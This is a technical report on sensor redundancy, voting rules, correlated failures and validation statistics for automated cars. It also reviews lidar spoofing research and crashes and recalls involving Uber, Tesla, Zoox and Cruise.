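The best condition also depends on which error is dangerous. Before swerving into the oncoming lane, the car must be sure that the lane is clear. One occupied cell should then be enough to rule out the swerve, since the chance of overlooking an object is only about two in a million. The car would stay out of almost every empty lane, which is frustrating but safe as long as it can brake instead.

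Fränzle and Hein also describe how a program could find the best condition. Some patterns, such as a single occupied cell, can't occur on a real road, so the engineer is free to decide how the car should respond to them. The program chooses the responses that detect the most real obstacles while keeping false triggers below a set limit. The researchers hadn't yet tested this on a car or in simulation.

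The gains depend on errors in different cells being independent, which the researchers assume for simplicity. But a single plume of spray can fill six neighbouring cells, and a patch of glare can hide six. In those cases, counting cells helps much less than the table suggests. Fränzle and Hein plan to extend the method to errors linked in space and time.

### When the conflict doesn't end

All these responses depend on the car soon resolving the conflict or passing the object. If a sensor is broken or misaligned, the conflict continues as the car moves, and braking for each report separately would make the car stop repeatedly.

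The car can slow down and keep driving. At a lower speed it needs to check a shorter stretch of road, and its sensors are more likely to agree about nearby objects than distant ones. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, the monitor compares the perception models only within a zone around the car, and the size of the zone depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. In a degraded mode, the car uses a different zone and may have a lower top speed.

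The other option is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping at once can be dangerous on a motorway or, as Hanselaar and colleagues add, on a railway crossing, so the car may have to drive on for several hundred metres to reach a hard shoulder or an exit. It has to rely on the same sensors whose disagreement caused the manoeuvre, so it should treat every obstacle that any of them reports as real, and go slowly enough that a false alarm causes only a short delay.

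## Testing whether the sensors fail independently

Voting rules and monitors protect the car only if one sensor usually detects what another misses. If fog hides a pedestrian from all three channels, they all report a clear road, and no rule for handling conflicts applies. The earlier calculations multiplied the channels' error rates, which is correct only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Most of the very small numbers in those calculations depend on that assumption.

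### Why driving alone can't prove it

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one dangerous sensing error in 10⁹ hours. Driving for 10⁹ hours without an error would not show that a car meets this target, because a car that errs exactly that often has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test, and a car that errs twice as often has a 14 per cent chance. For 95 per cent confidence, the car needs about 3 × 10⁹ error-free hours. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) arrive at about 2 × 10⁹ hours with a different statistical method in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German conference paper on proving that a car's perception is reliable.

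If each car drives 300 hours a year, 10⁹ hours of driving would take 3.3 million cars one year. Someone also has to establish what was really on the road. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that labelling enough camera images for a direct test against human drivers would cost more than a trillion euros even on favourable assumptions, which is over a quarter of Germany's economic output in 2019.

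### The argument for testing three channels separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing three channels separately and letting the majority decide. Let p be the chance that a channel makes a dangerous miss in an hour, and assume the same chance for a dangerous ghost. The majority can be wrong only if at least two channels are wrong together. For two channels, the model assumes

chance that both err ≤ c × p × p,

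where c measures how much their failures coincide. If the channels are independent, c is 1. If they err together 100 times as often as chance would produce, c is 100. There are three pairs of channels, so the majority misses a danger with a probability of at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, and adding the two gives 6cp².

Setting 6cp² equal to 10⁻⁹ gives the error rate allowed for each channel. The reciprocal of that rate is roughly the number of hours of driving needed to test each channel.

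| c | Errors each channel may make per hour | Test hours per channel | Share of one channel's errors that another may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁴ | 1 in 80,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁵ | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁶ | 1 in 800 |

A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would collect 8 × 10⁴ hours in about 100 days, and engineers could replay the recordings through each new version of the software. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three times as many hours, which is still manageable. The test hours grow with the square root of c, so a hundredfold increase in coinciding failures requires ten times as much driving.

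The last column is less reassuring. Even a c of 100, which sounds like a generous allowance for dependence, means that when one channel errs, another errs with it only once in 8,000 times. The test can't confirm this. A channel that just meets the limit makes about one error in 8 × 10⁵ hours, and one error is too few to show whether one in 8,000 coincides with another channel's. Mobileye's plan to test its camera system and its radar-lidar system in separate fleets adds to the problem, because cars that carry only one system produce no data on the two failing together.

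Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore rely on the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal for an obstacle, while a camera struggles in bad weather but isn't confused by metal. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts. Their model counts misses and ghosts separately, so those errors don't coincide.

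The argument about radar is convincing for many situations, but the argument about lidar leaves out that fog also shortens lidar's range. In dense fog, a pedestrian 50 m away is invisible to both the camera and the lidar, so a majority vote is wrong even if the radar is right.

### How a small correlation removes the saving

Berk and colleagues use the same target and majority rule but calculate that each sensor needs only about 1,000 hours. Their figure is lower because they divide the drive into half-second steps and count two errors as coinciding only if they fall in the same step. The formula 6cp², with p measured per hour, in effect treats two errors in the same hour as coinciding. With half-second steps, each sensor may err about once in 650 hours and still meet the target.

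This makes the result much more sensitive to dependence. Berk and colleagues describe dependence with a correlation, which is 0 if the sensors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For rare errors, it is roughly the chance that one sensor errs given that another does. If the correlation is 0.01, then by their formula, each sensor can make only one error in about 30 million hours. If it is 1, each sensor has to meet the target for the whole car, just as it would without redundancy.

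Berk and colleagues expect sensors that work on different physical principles to be only weakly dependent, and argue that the reduction in test hours would still be substantial. In this example, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the hours by a factor of about 30. However, 30 million hours per sensor is no more practical for most companies than a billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues obtain a similar result for two neural networks when the car needs only one of them to be right. If each fails with probability p and the correlation is ρ, both fail with a probability of approximately

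ρp + p².

If two networks each fail rarely and their failures have a correlation of 0.01, most joint failures come from that correlation rather than from chance. The second network then reduces the failure rate by a factor of only about 100, however good both networks are. In the most favourable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

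Even if the true correlation between sensor failures is zero, proving that it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. An engineer who hopes to avoid a billion hours of driving by assuming independence would need about a billion hours to confirm the assumption from driving data alone. Any shortcut has to come from knowledge of why sensors fail, or from tests in conditions chosen to make them fail.

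### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes several channels fail together. Suppose each of three channels misses one obstacle in 1,000, and 1 per cent of those misses have a cause that affects all three. The car then fails to detect one obstacle in 100,000.

| Rule | Obstacles missed if channels are independent | Obstacles missed if 1% of misses are shared |
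|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Majority | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unanimity | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The any-one rule suffers most, because its miss rate rises ten-thousandfold. If the channels fail independently, it misses 3,000 times fewer obstacles than the majority rule. If 1 per cent of misses are shared, it misses only about a quarter fewer, yet it brakes needlessly as often as before. Dependence therefore weakens the case for this strict safety-first rule, since an engineer who chose it for its 10⁻⁹ miss rate would be accepting many more false alarms for a small benefit.

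Reducing the errors that channels don't share leaves the shared errors in place, and so does adding a fourth channel with the same weakness. To meet BMW's example limit of one failure in two million blocked lanes, channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 could share at most one in every 2,000 of those misses.

Weather can create this dependence even if the channels are independent in any given weather. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 2,000 in ordinary conditions but one in 20 in heavy rain, and that 1 per cent of obstacles appear in heavy rain. On average each channel still misses about one in 1,000. But all three miss the same obstacle in 1.25 cases per million, almost always in heavy rain. That is over a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ obtained by cubing the average. If the car doesn't drive in heavy rain, the rate of triple misses falls to about one in eight billion. Excluding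 a condition from the operational design domain can therefore do more for the any-one rule than any improvement to the sensors.

Other common causes have nothing to do with weather. A strip of tyre on the road lies too flat for the lidar to detect, contrasts little with the asphalt in the camera image and reflects little of the radar signal. Mud may cover a camera and a lidar in the same housing. Sensors may share a power supply, a clock or a calibration procedure. If the people who labelled the training data for two networks overlooked the same kind of object, both networks can miss it even if they use entirely different sensors.

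*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) concludes that engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. It adds that coverage may differ around the car. A car with three kinds of sensor facing forward may have only one that works well towards the rear corner, so the three miss rates can't be multiplied together there. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that earlier studies of sensor faults mostly examined one type of sensor at a time. Such studies can be used to measure how a raindrop affects a camera, but not how often the same shower also disables the lidar.

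### How often real detectors fail together

Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recorded objects, so their counts give some evidence of whether the sensors fail independently. The table compares the share of objects that both detectors missed with the share expected if the misses were independent, which is the product of the two miss rates. All figures are percentages.

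| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 |
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 |

The camera and lidar do not fail independently at any distance. Within 10 m, the camera misses 16 per cent of the objects that the lidar detects and 33 per cent of those that the lidar misses. The ratio c, which is the fourth column divided by the fifth, is 1.8 within 10 m and 1.2 beyond 50 m.

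Comparing these values with the c of 100 in the earlier table makes them look more harmless than they are, because the maximum possible c depends on how often each channel fails. Two channels can't both fail more often than one of them does, so c can never exceed 1/p. If the camera misses 77 per cent of distant objects, c can be at most 1.3, and the measured value is close to that. For a channel that errs once in 100,000 hours, the maximum is 100,000. A c of 1.5 measured on detectors that miss a third or half of all objects therefore can't be assumed to hold for channels that almost never miss one.

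Many of the objects are hidden or far from the car's path, and the detectors are research models, so the counts are weak evidence about the misses that matter for braking. They do show that two detectors don't necessarily fail independently just because one uses light from the scene and the other uses laser pulses.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, both using the same kind of input, to recognise handwritten letters and photographs of ten types of object. When both networks learned from the same examples, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate examples lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving them different structures or starting values made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, each network misread one letter in ten overall, but when one misread a letter, the other misread it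 about six times in ten.

The researchers then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. This could bring the correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a toy version of different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed by as much as independence would.

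The researchers say that their handwriting results don't apply directly to physically different sensors, because some letters are illegible and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. The results are still relevant to designs that build several "independent" channels from the same camera, such as Mobileye's networks for lanes and traffic lights. Separate training data probably helps those channels more than separate network designs.

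### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

To count a sensor's misses, engineers normally need a reference, such as human labels for each recording or a better sensor on the test car. Such a reference is too expensive for millions of kilometres. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the sensors' agreement and disagreement.

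Suppose the radar detects 1,000 real objects and the lidar detects 990 of them. If the two sensors fail independently, the radar's objects are a fair sample for testing the lidar, so we can estimate without any labelling that the lidar misses about 1 per cent of objects. But suppose there were ten more objects that neither sensor detected. The lidar then missed 20 objects out of 1,010, or about 2 per cent, but comparing it with the radar still gives 1 per cent.

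Real sensors also report ghosts, objects that aren't there, so the radar's list isn't reliable either. The method treats the truth as unknown and jointly estimates how often an object is there, how often each sensor detects it, and how often each sensor reports a ghost. For three sensors, there are seven unknowns. At any moment the sensors can produce eight combinations of "object" and "no object", and since the shares of the eight add up to 100 per cent, the recordings supply seven independent numbers. These are just enough to find the seven unknowns if the sensors fail independently, but not to check whether they do. With five sensors there are 31 numbers and 11 unknowns, so the method can also estimate some dependence.

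Berk and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that the method finds the correct error rates as long as the statistical model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors. The method therefore still relies on an assumption about how the sensors' errors are related. An object that no sensor ever detects produces the same data as an empty road, and adding sensors of the same kinds won't change that.

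The method's main advantage is scale, because customers' cars could supply data from a wider range of weather and traffic than any test fleet. Berk and colleagues first tried it on simulated data, where they knew the truth. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* then applied it to real data from five sensors with overlapping views, using a high-resolution lidar and human labels as the reference. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) continues the work with field tests. It would be sensible to use the method to monitor a fleet for sensors that get worse, and to label a small sample of recordings by hand to look for objects that every sensor missed.

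### BMW's analysis of shared causes

BMW's engineers try to list the causes of dependence and simulate their effects, a step Werling and colleagues call dependent performance analysis. In their example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. An engineer who treats the two effects as unrelated will underestimate the risk.

For example, the car in BMW's model stops in 28 m from 60 km/h on a dry road, as calculated earlier. Suppose a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², which lengthens the stop to 43 m, and rain cuts the distance at which the sensors detect a stopped car from 60 m to 40 m. The car could still stop in time with only the poor grip or only the shorter detection distance, but with both it would hit the stopped car.

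The engineers first have to find out which conditions affect each channel. In one example, a vehicle protrudes into the lane, and the engineers vary its offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching automated car and the intensity of the rain. Changing one factor at a time in 100 runs shows that the offset and speed matter. A second plan tests all 16 combinations of low and high values, with six runs each, and these 96 runs show that the angle matters too. The first plan missed this because it changed the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect.

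Werling and colleagues generated these data from a formula, so the example is not evidence about real sensors, but it shows how a test plan can overlook a combination of conditions that makes a channel fail.

The engineers then draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and the probabilities of each effect depend on its causes. In the blocked-lane example, arrows run from the other vehicle's angle and offset and the automated car's speed to the detection distance of each of the three channels. If several quantities vary together in the fleet data, the engineers model them jointly, or add their common cause to the diagram if they lack data on the combination.

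A computer then draws many random scenes from the network and simulates the vote and the braking in each. All three channels face the same twisted vehicle in each scene, so their late detections tend to coincide, as they would on the road. This is much better than multiplying three average miss rates, and it requires far less driving than waiting for the channels to fail together. But the result leaves out any common cause that is missing from the diagram. A reviewer should therefore ask how the engineers compiled the list of causes, and whether anyone has checked it against cases in which two channels failed together.

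Sensor failures can also depend on the hazards themselves. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* that bad weather and dense traffic create hazards and also make perception failures more likely. If an engineer multiplies the failure rate on ordinary drives by the frequency of hazards, the result will underestimate how often the two coincide. The failure rate has to be measured in hazardous situations.

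### Sensors that someone deceives on purpose

An attacker who deceives a car's sensors can deliberately cause a common-cause failure, choosing when and where two sensors fail together, whereas random errors coincide by chance or because of a shared condition. No amount of testing on ordinary roads gives the probability of such a failure, and multiplying the sensors' miss rates to estimate it is meaningless.

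*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes testing cars with artificial perception errors and cites experiments that caused such errors. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers planted a false obstacle in the lidar data of Baidu's Apollo software. In simulation, a moving car braked hard, and a car waiting at a traffic light stayed there after the light turned green. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), researchers caused the opposite error by designing an object that software combining camera and lidar data failed to detect. Although the two sensors work on different physical principles, this did not guarantee that one would catch what the other missed.

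How many channels an attacker has to deceive depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Channels to deceive to stop the car | Channels to deceive to hide an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 3 | 1 |

With three channels, the number an attacker must deceive to stop the car and the number they must deceive to hide an obstacle always add up to four, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. If the car brakes when any one channel reports an obstacle, a false obstacle in a single channel is enough to stop it. If all three channels must agree, hiding a pedestrian from one is enough to keep the car from braking. A fourth channel raises the total to five. If the car then brakes when any two channels report an obstacle, an attacker must deceive two channels to stop it and three to hide an obstacle.

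On city streets, the risk of attack favours the any-one rule, because an attack that stops a slow taxi causes delay, while one that hides a pedestrian can kill. On a motorway, a sudden stop can kill too. The graded responses in the previous section limit this harm, since a report from only one channel would make the car slow gently at first. But a false obstacle could still keep the car stopped, because that channel can't distinguish it from a real one. Someone, perhaps a remote operator looking at the camera images, has to decide whether the car may move.

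In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl used simulation to test how false lidar data affect braking software. They inserted typical errors directly into the list of detected objects, without reproducing a physical attack. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car collided with it in 27.3 per cent of runs. The software treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

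The car in this study detected the vehicle ahead with lidar alone and began emergency braking only when a collision was 1.2 seconds away, so a delay of 0.6 seconds used up half the remaining time. The 27.3 per cent figure measures how fragile that design is, not how often attacks would succeed against cars on the road. If a camera channel had also tracked the vehicle and the car had followed the any-one rule, losing the lidar's detection would not have delayed the braking. Under the unanimity rule, losing it would have delayed the braking even with two other working channels.

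Ganiuly and colleagues also inserted a ghost ahead of the car, which triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs. None of these runs ended in a collision, but the headway fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7 per cent of them, which increases the risk of a rear-end crash. In nearly three-quarters of the false stops, the ghost lasted less than 0.3 seconds. One safeguard the researchers propose is to brake hard only after an object has persisted for a short time.

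Waiting 0.3 seconds would remove most of those stops, but in the earlier example of late braking from 30 m/s, the car would hit a real obstacle at about 10 m/s (37 km/h). The filter also works better against noise than against an attacker, who may be able to keep a ghost in place for longer. A second channel with a good view of the same stretch of road is a stronger check, provided the car slows down while it waits for that channel's report.

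## What crashes, recalls and fleet records show

Crash investigations, recall filings and fleet statistics record what cars have done on the road, while formulas and test plans can only estimate how often a car will miss an obstacle or brake unnecessarily. Few of these records include the data from each sensor, so outsiders can follow it closely in only two of the cases below, the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023.

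### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and she was not near a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted to drive itself, was travelling at about 71 km/h with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data.

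The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no faults in them. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
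| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown (lidar) | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The software used each object's classification to predict where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people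 crossing outside a crosswalk.

The radar and the lidar both detected an object but at first disagreed about what it was, and the lidar classifications then contradicted one another. Even the strict safety-first rule would have acted too late if it covered only objects already in the car's lane, because the software did not place the pedestrian there until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car had to react about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

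If the rule had also covered objects that could reach the lane before the car did, it would have applied from the first detection, when the car was about 108 m away and could have stopped by braking at only 2 m/s². Such a rule has to use the object's movement, since otherwise the car would brake for every vehicle in the next lane. But Uber's software kept deleting its record of that movement.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber estimated that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but it made this estimate already knowing about the crash.

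### The delay and the disabled brakes

When the software finally determined, 1.2 seconds before the impact, that the woman was in the car's path, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, into every emergency. The software defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

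After the pause, the car was designed to brake at up to 7 m/s² if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to slow gradually and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The Tempe police determined that the car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had done so 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, it would have hit her at roughly 23 km/h. The outcome therefore resulted partly from the pause and partly from the decision to brake hard only when that would prevent the collision altogether. Uber later changed the software so that it also brakes hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

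Like a driver assistance system, Uber's design relied on the operator to watch the road and act as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. These counts don't separate needless stops from justified ones, so they don't show how many of the 25 followed a false alarm.

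The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the true result might have been worse.

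In those simulations Volvo's system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking without delay. If both systems had been able to apply the brakes, the car would have followed an any-one rule for emergency braking. BMW's Arbiter does the ranking that the Volvo's brake module could not.

### Needless braking in Teslas

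The largest public record of false alarms comes from Tesla owners. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no reason while a driver assistance system controlled their speed. It had received 354 complaints, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, it had 758 complaints.

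NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries. In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The driver then pressed the accelerator and drove on.

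These figures fit the earlier calculation that gentle braking would shrink the gap to the car behind by at most 7 to 13 m, which is less than the gap most following drivers leave. NHTSA also concluded that the cars behind had not lost enough distance to cause a collision. But the Tesla drivers limited the loss of speed by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that. The record therefore supports treating short, partial slowdowns as a low hazard, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the cars had kept braking.

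NHTSA has not established which sensor or software caused the false alarms. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road, which points to the camera software, since shadows don't affect radar. The agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. If the cameras were responsible, removing radar did not end the needless braking and may have added to it, contrary to Elon Musk's claim that radar made the cars less safe.

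That inference is weak. Complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and the press coverage of both, so publicity may explain part of the increase. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce the problem, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, though some owners may simply have stopped writing to the agency. Complaints about needless braking also can't show whether Tesla reduced it by letting the cars miss more real obstacles.

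NHTSA added that closing the case does not amount to a finding that the cars have no safety defect.

### Rear-end crashes behind Zoox cars

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a much smaller fleet, but needless braking in its cars did injure people. On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox test car. The car's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Zoox described both crashes in a chronology for NHTSA. Both cars had a safety driver on board.

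NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024 because of these two crashes. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) estimated the fleet at 500 vehicles. The agency then asked Zoox for data on every hard stop that the software had commanded, using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that the cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists, and that three of these caused injuries. On 13 March 2025 Zoox recalled the software in all 258 of its vehicles, which it had already updated, and NHTSA closed the case at the end of that month.

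Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because the crashes were minor and the situations that led to them were rare. It reported no further occurrences after 28 April 2024, and said it filed the recall because of the agency's position and to be transparent. Nobody outside the company can check how rare the situations were without the number of miles driven.

Weast's view that needless braking causes only discomfort depended on drivers behind keeping a safe distance, and that condition failed twice in five days.

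Neither the recall nor the chronology mentions a disagreement between sensors. The cyclist and the motorcycle were both real, and the software apparently detected them correctly but misjudged where they were going or what danger they posed. A count of false alarms that included only objects that weren't there would therefore miss both crashes. A vote among the sensors could not have prevented these stops, since all three could have agreed on where the cyclist was. Braking was also the wrong response in San Francisco, because it doesn't help a car avoid a vehicle approaching from behind.

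### Injured test drivers

Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car, even if nothing hits it. In September 2026, two articles summarised data that TechCrunch had obtained from the US workplace safety regulator. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, notes that Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, accounted for 11 of the injuries in 2025.

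The injuries had several causes. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. A driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days after a braking event that nobody explained, and in at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers said their cars stopped for debris that wasn't there and were still braking too hard in July 2026. Some of the abrupt stops came from "nogo" events, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole driving system.

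The stop for the children was presumably correct, although earlier or gentler braking might have spared the driver. The shutdowns come from a fallback that stops the car hard instead of slowing it in a controlled way. Only the stop for non-existent debris and perhaps the unexplained stops were false alarms about obstacles, and neither article identifies the sensor responsible. Mogg suggests that Waymo's software may have wrongly detected an obstacle in the unexplained cases, but no published data confirm this.

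Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with people at the wheel. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that its test fleet has had few injuries for the millions of miles it has driven. That may be true, but an engineer should still count these injuries as part of the harm of a needless stop. The earlier limit of one needless emergency stop in 20,000 hours was based only on rear-end crashes. If such a stop can also injure the people in the car, the limit has to be stricter, especially for a taxi whose passengers may not expect sudden braking.

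### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused some of the harm. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m.

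Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the consulting firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to analyse the crash. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had a clear view of her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before its own impact, and after that it classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 m ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have kept the robotaxi from hitting her, but the software commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 30 km/h.

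By then the software was no longer tracking a pedestrian. It braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead and treated whatever was there as a possible person. This is close to the safety-first rule, and Koopman counts it among the things that went right. But because the software took half a second to react, the car could no longer avoid her.

The worst error came after the car had stopped. The collision detector wrongly registered a side impact, and the software began a minimal risk manoeuvre about a twentieth of a second after the car came to rest. An error in the map also contributed. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was moving again.

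Conflicting readings played a part, though the software never recorded a conflict. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the space close to the car and beneath it. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but didn't classify or track them, so the planner received no object to avoid and the car drove on. Preventing this would have required two rules. The software must not treat a place as clear because a sensor with no view of it detects nothing there, and it must treat a person who disappears right beside the car as still present until a sensor with a view shows otherwise.

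The car stopped dragging the woman because its software misdiagnosed a fault. One wheel was spinning against her leg, so the wheels turned at different speeds. The software took this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The car could otherwise have driven up to 30 m. Stopping was the right response to a reading that didn't make sense, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

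Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the parts worked as designed. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from remote staff, because its recent data indicated that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of them. He also notes that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Waiting for approval would leave the car blocking a lane for a minute or two. On a city street, that is a minor problem compared with moving while someone is underneath. On a motorway, the decision to wait would have to account for the danger of a rear-end crash.

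California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the state's view that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after a crash, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In November, Cruise recalled the automated driving systems in 950 vehicles.

On 8 May 2025, nineteen months after the Cruise crash, a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco nearly repeated it. A person on an electric scooter ran into the stopped, empty robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch them. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that below 0.5 m/s the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. The report adds that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Koopman recommends this kind of check, but the car still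 began to move after this impact.

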